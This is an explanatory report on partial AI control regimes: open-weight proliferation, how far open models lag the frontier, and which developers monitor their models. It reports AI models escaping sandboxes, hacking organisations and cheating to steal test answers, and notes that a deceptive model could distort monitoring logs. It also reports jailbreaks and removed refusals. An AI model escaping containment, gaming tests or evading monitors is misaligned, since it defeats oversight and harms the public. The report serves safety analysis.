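# Proliferation and uneven adoption as a gap in partial AI control regimes

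## What control measures cover, and the argument that partial adoption protects no one

A control measure is a safeguard that limits what an AI system can do even if the system has harmful goals. Developers that use control measures monitor their systems, restrict what the systems can access, and keep the most capable ones in closed computing environments. Only some developers and operators of advanced AI apply such measures, a situation called a partial control regime. Others deploy comparably capable systems without them, and anyone can download some of those systems and run them privately. Researchers who worry about people losing control of AI disagree over how much protection a partial control regime gives, and one line of argument leads to the conclusion that it gives none.

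### Control and alignment

Control is a backup for alignment, which means training an AI system not to pursue harmful goals. Nobody can yet check reliably whether that training has worked, because a system with harmful goals might behave well in tests and badly afterwards. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), the nonprofit Redwood Research proposed that developers make sure their systems cannot cause a disaster even if they try. It compared this to a company that takes security seriously, which cannot guarantee that all its employees are loyal and so limits the damage a few disloyal ones could do. If a developer has both defences in place, a system that is secretly working against it causes a catastrophe only when both fail.

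Much of this is ordinary computer security that treats the AI as the intruder, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explained in 2025. Monitoring means that people or other AI systems review the actions of an AI agent (a system that acts on its own rather than only answering questions) and step in when something looks suspicious. Restricted permissions give the agent only the access its task requires. For example, it might be able to propose a change to a company's code, but a person has to approve the change before it takes effect. Containment keeps the system in an isolated environment, or sandbox, typically with no internet access.

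Containment can fail. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of a sandbox, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test answers. OpenAI did not notice for several days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access and monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. The company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment.

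Redwood Research does not expect control to work on arbitrarily powerful AI, because the people and weaker AI systems overseeing it would eventually fall too far behind it in capability. Redwood also guessed that control might take about 10% of a company's resources once AI had doubled the pace of the company's work, which gives a competitor in a hurry some reason to skip it.

### Where the measures stop

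Who runs a model largely determines whether anyone can impose control measures on it. People can use a closed model only through servers run by its developer or the developer's partners, so the developer can see the traffic and cut users off. For example, CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that Anthropic had banned accounts after finding that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), modify them and run the result on their own hardware, so no one can monitor all the copies. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), the AI researcher Stephen Casper pointed out that users can easily disable safeguards placed around such a model and, with enough work,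 undo those trained into it.

In the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Nvidia and dozens of other companies urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models, but conceded that the original developer cannot control weights once they are released.

An uncontrolled deployment is an AI system that someone runs without control measures, whether intentionally or not. Examples include a small firm that connects a downloaded model to its email and servers without thinking to monitor it, and a person who strips out the safeguards on purpose. An open-weight model can be controlled, as when a bank puts a downloaded model behind its own monitors, and a closed model can be uncontrolled, as when a laboratory runs its own model with no monitor. In practice, open-weight and uncontrolled deployments probably overlap heavily, since CSET judged in 2025 that advanced control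 still needed work before it would be feasible for organisations other than AI companies, including those that deploy open-weight models.

Such deployments can multiply in two ways. One is proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it before. For example, in July 2026 Axios described Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as approaching the performance of the leading American models (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). Its release gave that level of ability to anyone who could afford to run the model on their own hardware. The other is uneven adoption, differences in safeguards among actors who already have the capability. In 2025 CSET observed that OpenAI had shown less interest in control than Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although all three were building frontier models.

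OpenAI has since tightened its safeguards a great deal, so a company can close its part of an adoption gap by changing its policy, but Moonshot could not recall Kimi K3 even if it wanted to.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that a partial control regime protects no one runs as follows.

1. A control measure acts only on the deployments to which someone applies it.
2. Someone will deploy systems of comparable capability without such measures.
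3. One such deployment can cause a catastrophe wherever it runs.
4. Neither controlled systems nor other defences would stop it in time.

So the measures that some developers adopt protect no one from that catastrophe.

Andrew Dickson argued much of this case in a 2025 forum post, *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*. Premise 1 is close to a definition and hard to reject. Less obviously, a developer's measures cover every customer who uses its closed model through its servers, but they stop applying if somebody steals the weights. The programmer known as antirez noted in July 2026 that a closed model is only a few terabytes of data, and that one person with access and bad intentions could put the world back in the position of having an open one.

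Premise 2 is a prediction, and "comparable" in it has to mean comparable to a system capable of causing a catastrophe, which may be weaker than the best system of the day. An open-weight model a year behind the frontier satisfies the premise if last year's frontier models were already dangerous enough. If nothing yet built is that dangerous, even a model one month behind does not satisfy it.

Dickson supports premise 3 by arguing that once AI systems can work alone for long periods and research ways to improve their own abilities, a single loss of control anywhere could be catastrophic for the whole world. This is a claim about future systems, and he offers no measurement for it. Biology is the clearest example of how harm could cross borders. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei worried that capable models might help someone quickly turn pandemic-level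 viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years at best. Amodei had human attackers in mind, but a virus would spread the same way whether the operator or the AI planned its release.

His example also bears on premise 4, which is disputed. The Center for AI Safety holds that offence generally has the advantage over defence. The companies behind the open-weights letter reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They can cite Hugging Face, which investigated the July attack with open-weight models after the guardrails on leading closed models blocked the work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a related objection in reply to Dickson, arguing that controlled systems can help defend against uncontrolled ones.

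Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion applies only to catastrophes that begin in uncontrolled deployments. A developer's measures still prevent the catastrophes that its own systems would have caused. Developers do sometimes lose control of their own systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that several Claude models had left supposedly sealed environments and hacked into three organisations, as early as April 2026. The damage seems to have been limited, but a more capable model might cause more, and preventing that is worth something even if other developers' systems remain uncontrolled.

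Suppose the careful developer's systems carry a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and everyone else's carry an independent 20% chance. The total risk is 28%, and perfect control at the careful developer would reduce it to 20%. If everyone else's systems carry a 90% chance, perfect control at the careful developer would reduce the total only from 91% to 90%. The benefit shrinks as the outside risk grows, but it reaches zero only when catastrophe from outside is certain.

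Dickson does not dispute this, and he regards basic precautions in laboratories as much better than none. His strongest claim is that as long as the public has one powerful open model, the global risk of losing control is roughly what it would be if every model in that class were open. That gives a developer little reason to think that keeping its weights private makes the world safe from open models, but it is not a reason to stop monitoring the models it has.

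### Is loss of control mainly a laboratory problem?

During a week at the Constellation research centre in August 2024, Dickson asked several people working on control why nearly all their research concerned models inside leading laboratories. The most common answer was that dangerous behaviour would appear there first, and that the laboratories' lead over open models would give the world time to react. Earlier that year, Redwood Research had said it expected a delay of one to three years between a few leading developers reaching AI that could greatly reduce later risks and other actors imposing large risks. It thought this delay "might be sufficient". By February 2026, Dickson estimated in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* that open models were only six to twelve months behind.

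A lead of any length helps only if people use it, and Dickson's 2025 post mostly explains why they might not. First, the laboratory that sees the danger has to report it. At the time, even Anthropic, whose disclosure commitments he thought were probably the strongest, promised to publish summaries only for deployed models, not those still in development. Other people then have to agree that the evidence is serious, and no standard exists for deciding that. Every other capable developer has to stop releasing open models, though some are committed to open release on principle. If they don't stop, governments have to make them, and the rule would have to be global because companies could move the work to a country without it.

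The events of July 2026 partly tested this chain. OpenAI disclosed what its models had done, and Anthropic looked for similar cases and published them. That was better than Dickson had feared, although OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. There was no comparable move to stop releasing open models, and within about a week of Hugging Face's announcement, dozens of companies had signed the letter defending them. This is weak evidence for Dickson, because the models that escaped were closed and the harm was small, so halting open releases was not an obvious response.

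Daniel Kokotajlo holds a version of the laboratory view that does not depend on anyone halting releases. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and advances extremely fast. Dickson's *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025) criticised the scenario for leaving out open models, and Kokotajlo answered in the comments that during such an acceleration a one-year lag "means irrelevance". Dickson then asked how a rogue AI with the abilities of 2027 could be terrifying in 2027 and not worth a mention in 2028. Kokotajlo replied that by 2028 far stronger systems would be in use throughout the economy and the military, and would probably find and stop anyone using the older model to build a weapon. He added that he was not confident of this.

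The two men disagree about whether danger is a fixed property of a model or depends on the defences around it. Kokotajlo can grant premise 2, that somebody will run the older model without safeguards, but he denies premise 4. His answer is reasonable if progress is as fast as in his scenario, and he said himself that it depends on the speed. It is much weaker for a slower world, in which open models become dangerous well before anybody has those defences. Dickson also objects that the defences would amount to worldwide surveillance backed by military force, which no single country could realistically introduce.

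More recent defenders of the laboratory view argue that the leading laboratories are the more urgent concern. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a forum post by danielms (2026), argues that the pressing danger is AI systems at the leading companies building ever more powerful successors. He thinks open-weight models are not capable enough to start that process and the smaller laboratories lack the computing power for it. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models. antirez also thinks the first serious accident will very likely happen inside a leading laboratory, since open models are released after testing and some time after similar closed models. The escapes of 2026 support their view of where trouble starts. Dickson could agree with all of this and still ask what happens when models with the same abilities can be downloaded.

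### Which premise each remedy attacks

Compute governance uses control over AI chips and data centres to govern who can train or run advanced AI. If it worked, premise 2 would be false, because nobody without safeguards could obtain or run a sufficiently dangerous system. A pivotal act is a much more drastic way to make premise 2 false, in which one actor, usually a single AI project, takes some large action that prevents all others from building or running dangerous AI. Amodei's preferred remedy, mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, also targets premise 2. He accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part.

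Detection is a response to premise 4, not premise 2. Rogue deployments are AI agents that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. Proponents of detection want to find these agents early enough for someone to shut them down.

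## How dangerous capabilities reach developers who use no control measures

Premise 2 of the argument is that someone will deploy comparably capable systems without control measures. This combines the predictions that the capability will reach other actors and that some of them will not use safeguards. The first prediction is easier to check because several groups have measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with the leading models. A capability can spread when its developer publishes the model's weights, someone leaks or steals them, a competitor trains its own model on the original's outputs, or a competitor independently builds an equivalent as training gets cheaper.

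### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them gets the model's full ability without paying for its training. The developer also gives up most of its means of dealing with misuse, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, filter requests, repair a safeguard when someone finds a hole in it, or withdraw the model. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, it can restrict a closed model the same day, but copies of an open model stay in circulation.

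Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that licence terms are a weak substitute. For example, Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes. They also cite research showing that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it to a harmless task, and that standard tests often miss the change. Some people who deploy models without control measures may therefore think their models are still safe.

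The best-documented case of users removing a model's trained refusals is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested it at Anthropic and got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that after the researchers modified the weights, the refusal rate on two sets of harmful requests fell from above 90% to 2% or 3%, while the model's general scientific ability stayed about the same. Several outside developers published modified versions within days of the launch, so people can use GLM-5.3 without its refusals even if they don't know how to remove them.

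Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the previous model in the series, GLM-5.2, whose safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

The largest open models need expensive hardware, which slows their spread a little. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*.

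### Theft and imitation

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the frontier model itself, with no lag. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) lists competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the actors who might steal weights. A government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so only one more actor would have the capability, whereas a public leak would amount to an open release. Lag measurements count only announced models, so they would miss a secret theft.

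Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A competitor sends many requests to a closed model, collects the replies and trains its own model on them. The competitor doesn't need the closed model's weights, only the access that the developer sells to customers. Many observers think distillation explains much of the recent progress of Chinese developers, though several of those developers deny it, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports.

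Closed developers are making distillation harder. Anthropic described new defences against it in October 2026, and companies increasingly hide the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers, which is valuable training material for copying the model. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that these defences and tighter limits on chips could widen the gap between Chinese and leading American models from between three and six months to about nine. Measurements so far neither confirm nor rule out this forecast.

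One result suggests that a distilled model may not always stay well below the model it imitates, even on unfamiliar tasks. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports results from ten private hacking scenarios, which security researchers built on vulnerabilities they had discovered themselves, including one that let them take over accounts at a major American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did better on these than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out only two months earlier. The vulnerabilities were not public, so GLM-5.1 is unlikely to have learned the answers in training. However, ten scenarios is a small sample, and nobody has shown that GLM-5.1 was distilled.

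Distillation also requires access to the model being copied, which developers can restrict. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Four months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 nearly matched its success rate on one test of this skill. Z.ai probably had little opportunity to copy Mythos directly, so its own training more likely explains the result.

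### Independent reproduction

Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of how this happens. A developer invests *i* dollars in computing power for training, usually called compute. The price performance of hardware, *f<sub>h</sub>*, determines how many operations that money buys, and the efficiency of algorithms, *f<sub>a</sub>*, determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs. Performance is therefore

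*p* = *f<sub>a</sub>*(*f<sub>h</sub>*(*i*)).

As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same investment also buys a better model over time, which they call the performance effect. The developers with the largest budgets benefit from the performance effect too, so they can keep advancing while others gain access to the capabilities those developers had earlier.

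Suppose models gain capability X at a certain level of performance. A leading company reaches that level first. Later a mid-sized company can afford to train a model that good, and eventually an individual can. By then the leading company has a much better model, but the individual still has X. If X is the ability to cause a catastrophe, the access effect is what makes premise 2 true.

Training costs can fall steeply. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every six and a half months. At that pace, a training run costing $100 million, the upper figure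 reported for OpenAI's GPT-4, would cost $1 million after just over three and a half years. This projection is only illustrative, because algorithms for language models may improve at a different rate.

Well-funded competitors don't have to wait for the price to fall that far. In May 2025, three months after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of its open-weight model R1 that matched Sonnet on an Epoch AI index combining scores from many tests. Epoch estimates that R1 used about an eighth of the training compute. Cheaper chips cannot account for a drop that large in three months. DeepSeek may have used better algorithms or distillation, or Epoch's estimate for Sonnet may be too high, since Anthropic does not disclose the figure.

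In the model of Pilz and colleagues, some forces widen the leaders' advantage. The leaders have raised their spending much faster than anyone else, and they have stopped publishing many of their algorithmic advances, which now spread mainly when employees change jobs or other developers discover them independently. A performance ceiling would narrow that advantage. For example, classifiers of handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with more money can improve on them very little, and everyone else catches up.

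They also note that specialised models, which may need little compute, are an exception to the rule that large developers find dangerous capabilities first. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. If a similarly small model turned out to be useful for designing biological weapons, there might be no period when only a few large companies had it.

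GLM-5.3 shows another way to reproduce a capability cheaply. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text. Its scores on tests of exploitation (turning a software flaw into a working attack) more than doubled. Z.ai described this as an emergent ability that grew faster than it expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately had the model practise cyber tasks. GLM-5.2's weights were already public by then, so any other group with enough skill and computing power could have tried the same thing. Publishing a model can therefore make it easier for others to develop abilities that the model itself does not yet have.

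### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure lag by scoring an open-weight model, finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counting the months between the two releases.

AISI did this for hacking ability in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as analysing an unfamiliar program or attacking a website. A technically minded novice could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight call for an expert with a decade or more of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could read and write up to 2.5 million tokens (chunks of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

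The second test had models carry out a whole attack on simulated computer networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and a model might stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. From both tests, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025.

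Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models in general ability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch looked back to the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This method favors open models because it counts a statistical tie as having caught up. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

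AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They did not express the gap in months, but the results show that a model can be well behind the leaders and still cross a worrying threshold. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so they concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, which makes it easier than most real targets.

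Kimi K3 did worse on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

GLM-5.3 came out the following month. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's own runs of ExploitBench, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder internal test, it took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. Over one day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown browser flaws and combined them into a working attack. Epoch AI later found that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes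 into attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and in July AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat them. By August, an open model had nearly caught up with Mythos, at least on ExploitBench. Longer attacks were still harder for it. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

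*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general estimate. On 3 December, it put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, 177 days behind. CAISI had earlier estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind in general ability (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

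| Who measured it | Open-weight model | Type of test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI, as Digital Watch reports | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
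| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, September 2026, as Kumari reports | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag behind the frontier vary partly because they test different kinds of ability, but not in a consistent direction. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber ability than in general ability. Epoch's figures suggest the reverse, although its cyber estimate came five months after its general one and concerns a different model. Even for GLM-5.3's cyber ability alone, CAISI estimated a lag of four months and Epoch estimated six to seven. Any single lag estimate is probably uncertain by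 two or three months.

Developers can also tune their models to particular tests. According to Z.ai's own figures, reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 beat the leading American models of the time at finding known vulnerabilities on CyberGym, a public test, so it had no lag by that measure alone. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Epoch sees the same pattern and thinks open developers may tune their models to public tests more aggressively. If so, public tests understate the lag.

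The lag tends to be longer on long tasks than on short ones, as in AISI's results. This matters for loss of control because a system that escaped its operators would have to carry out long plans without help.

A low token limit can also distort the comparison, because it may hide a stronger model's advantage on tasks it could complete with more tokens. Lyptus Research measured the hacking tasks models can complete by how long they take a human. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI checked for this problem on its short tasks by raising the limit to 50 million tokens and using a larger set of 96 tasks, and the open models still matched the same closed ones.

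Equal token limits may be unfair to open models in another way, because their tokens are cheaper. A full run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore give an open model more attempts. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so a determined user might get somewhat better results.

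Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes keep their most capable models unreleased. Its index omits models that nobody outside the company can test, so when such models exist, the lag behind these companies' best models is longer than the published figure. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.3 partly corrects for this because it included American models that only vetted users could access.

### What a lag of a few months implies

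These measurements support the capability half of premise 2, at least for hacking. Hacking abilities that only leading closed models had in early 2026 were available by the summer in models anyone could download. There is much less evidence for other abilities that could matter in a catastrophe, such as evading human oversight or designing pathogens, and AISI warns against applying its cyber figures to them.

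The lag of open models also depends on what developers choose to publish. If the companies behind the best open models kept their next models closed, the lag would grow even if those companies were as capable as before. They would still have the capabilities, and whether they controlled them would depend on their own policies.

The difference in ability between a leading model and a follower depends on how fast ability is growing as well as on the lag in months. If ability doubles every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks models can handle had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. It also found that open models were 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. With that lag, an open model could handle tasks about two thirds as long as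 the leader could at the older pace, and half as long at the newer one. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, it could handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

A short lag and a large difference in ability can easily occur together when the leading models are improving quickly, and this may already be happening. Raschka calculates from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis's scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro is only three months behind. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that on the same company's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 and the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. The lag and the scores may not be strictly comparable, because the company recently changed how it calculates the index, which slightly lowered Chinese models' scores.

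The lag determines how long it takes for a dangerous ability to become available without safeguards, which matters for premise 2. The difference in ability matters more for premise 4, because it affects whether stronger, controlled systems could stop a weaker one. Kokotajlo's claim that a one-year lag "means irrelevance" is about the difference in ability. But an open model that can write a working browser exploit remains dangerous to anyone whose browser still has the flaw, however far ahead the leaders get.

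## Which developers have adopted control measures

The rest of premise 2 is a prediction that some actors with a dangerous capability will not use control measures. This is harder to check than the spread of capabilities, because anyone can test a published model but few outsiders can see what a company does on its own servers. News that a developer has adopted safeguards can also mean that it has published a policy, that it has a measure in use, or that someone has shown the measure works. The measure might cover only the public's use of a model, or the developer's own use as well.

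### From a written policy to a working measure

Policies are the easiest control measures to count. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and assesses how developers manage them. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but not Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek, which have made several of the best open-weight models. DeepSeek issued a policy in December 2026.

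These policies do not always include control measures. All twelve policies describe safeguards for deployed models, but in METR's summary only three, from Google DeepMind, xAI and the South Korean company Naver, cover misalignment or loss of control. The other nine mainly address people misusing models to build weapons or hack computers, and AI speeding up AI research. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting development, although some, including OpenAI's, also contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets the developer relax its safeguards if a competitor has already created the same risk.

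xAI passes the policy test and may fail the next one. Its policy covers loss of control and sets numerical thresholds for some risks. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI has no procedure that ties a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, and no public plan for monitoring or controlling the models it uses internally. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and a panel of outside experts grades AI companies for its index. xAI might monitor its models without publishing a plan, but outsiders cannot tell.

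A developer may also adopt a measure that doesn't work. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it relied on safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous hacking requests from ordinary users. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's word for how well the safeguards worked.

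Safeguards on public use don't cover the developer's own use of a model, which normally starts before release. Staff may use a new model to write code and run experiments on the company's systems, and a filter on customers' requests doesn't apply to that work. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it manages several risks less strictly in internal use than in public use. One of them is scheming, in which a model appears aligned while pursuing other goals.

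### What companies disclose about internal monitoring

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about monitoring and controlling models inside the company. Google DeepMind had an early sketch of a plan without technical details, and the other seven had no public plan.

Some of the seven had at least written something relevant. OpenAI's policy listed four possible measures, including a second AI that watches an agent's actions and a log that nobody can edit, but only as examples of what it might do once a model became highly capable at hacking. Anthropic promised that once AI could do all the work of its junior researchers, it would explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Z.ai reported in a survey that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had rehearsed an emergency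 in the past year. A rollback would work on Z.ai's own hosted service, but not on copies people had already downloaded.

The Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that companies whose leaders spoke openly about existential risk had still not produced credible internal monitoring and control. It named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai.

The 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June and adds the French company Mistral. OpenAI changed the most, going from listing possible measures to running one. A second model, set to its highest reasoning effort, reviewed the full record of each standard internal coding agent, including the agent's written reasoning. It alerted the company to actions that seemed to conflict with the user's intent or company rules. The table gives the institute's findings for each company.

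| Company | November 2025 | June 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No public plan; promise to explain its safeguards later | Promise to log all critical AI development work and have AI analyse the logs | Yes |
| OpenAI | No public plan; list of possible measures | Monitor in use on standard internal coding agents | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Early sketch | Extra safeguards, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, if it judges the internal risk unacceptable without them | Yes |
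| Meta | Nothing found | Promise to assess the risks of internal use regularly | Yes |
| Z.ai | No public plan; emergency measures in its survey answers | No public plan; logging and live monitoring in its survey answers | Yes |
| xAI | Nothing found | Nothing found | No |
| DeepSeek | Nothing found | Nothing found | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Nothing found | Nothing found | No |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Nothing found | No |

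The last column comes from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Its close match with the column before it is suspicious, because the institute found nothing at exactly the four companies that did not answer its survey. Z.ai had no public plan either, but it told the institute that it keeps all internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, analyses every internal interaction for abnormal activity, and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious outputs. On paper, that is more specific than anything in the index for Google DeepMind or Meta, yet Z.ai would have looked the same as DeepSeek if it had not answered.

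Some of the four silent companies may therefore have undisclosed measures. They probably have fewer than Z.ai, since a company with good safeguards has some reason to advertise them, but this is a guess. Z.ai's answers are self-reported.

The institute can miss measures at American companies too, because it looks for published plans. It credited Anthropic mainly with promises, but Anthropic already had a system for monitoring its agents, and METR lists that system among those it has tried to defeat. Having AI analyse the logs also creates a new difficulty because, as the institute warns, a sufficiently deceptive model could hide or distort the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems will do much of the research behind its risk assessments.

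The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ for existential safety, the category that includes internal monitoring. Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. The grades also reflect each company's long-term strategy and safety research, so they only roughly indicate its use of control measures.

Evidence about safety testing is similarly incomplete. The documentation for DeepSeek's open-weight model v3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention any tests for dangerous abilities. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* acknowledges that DeepSeek might have run such tests without publishing the results.

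### Who lets outsiders check

Assessors with access to a company's systems can check things they couldn't check through a survey. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. The report includes no other companies, so it has no information from inside xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. According to its website, METR has also piloted risk assessments with Amazon, but that may refer to a separate exercise.

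A company's absence is hard to interpret because participants could leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information. If six companies had started and the two with the weakest monitoring had left, readers would have seen the same four names as if only those four had joined. It is possible that no company left.

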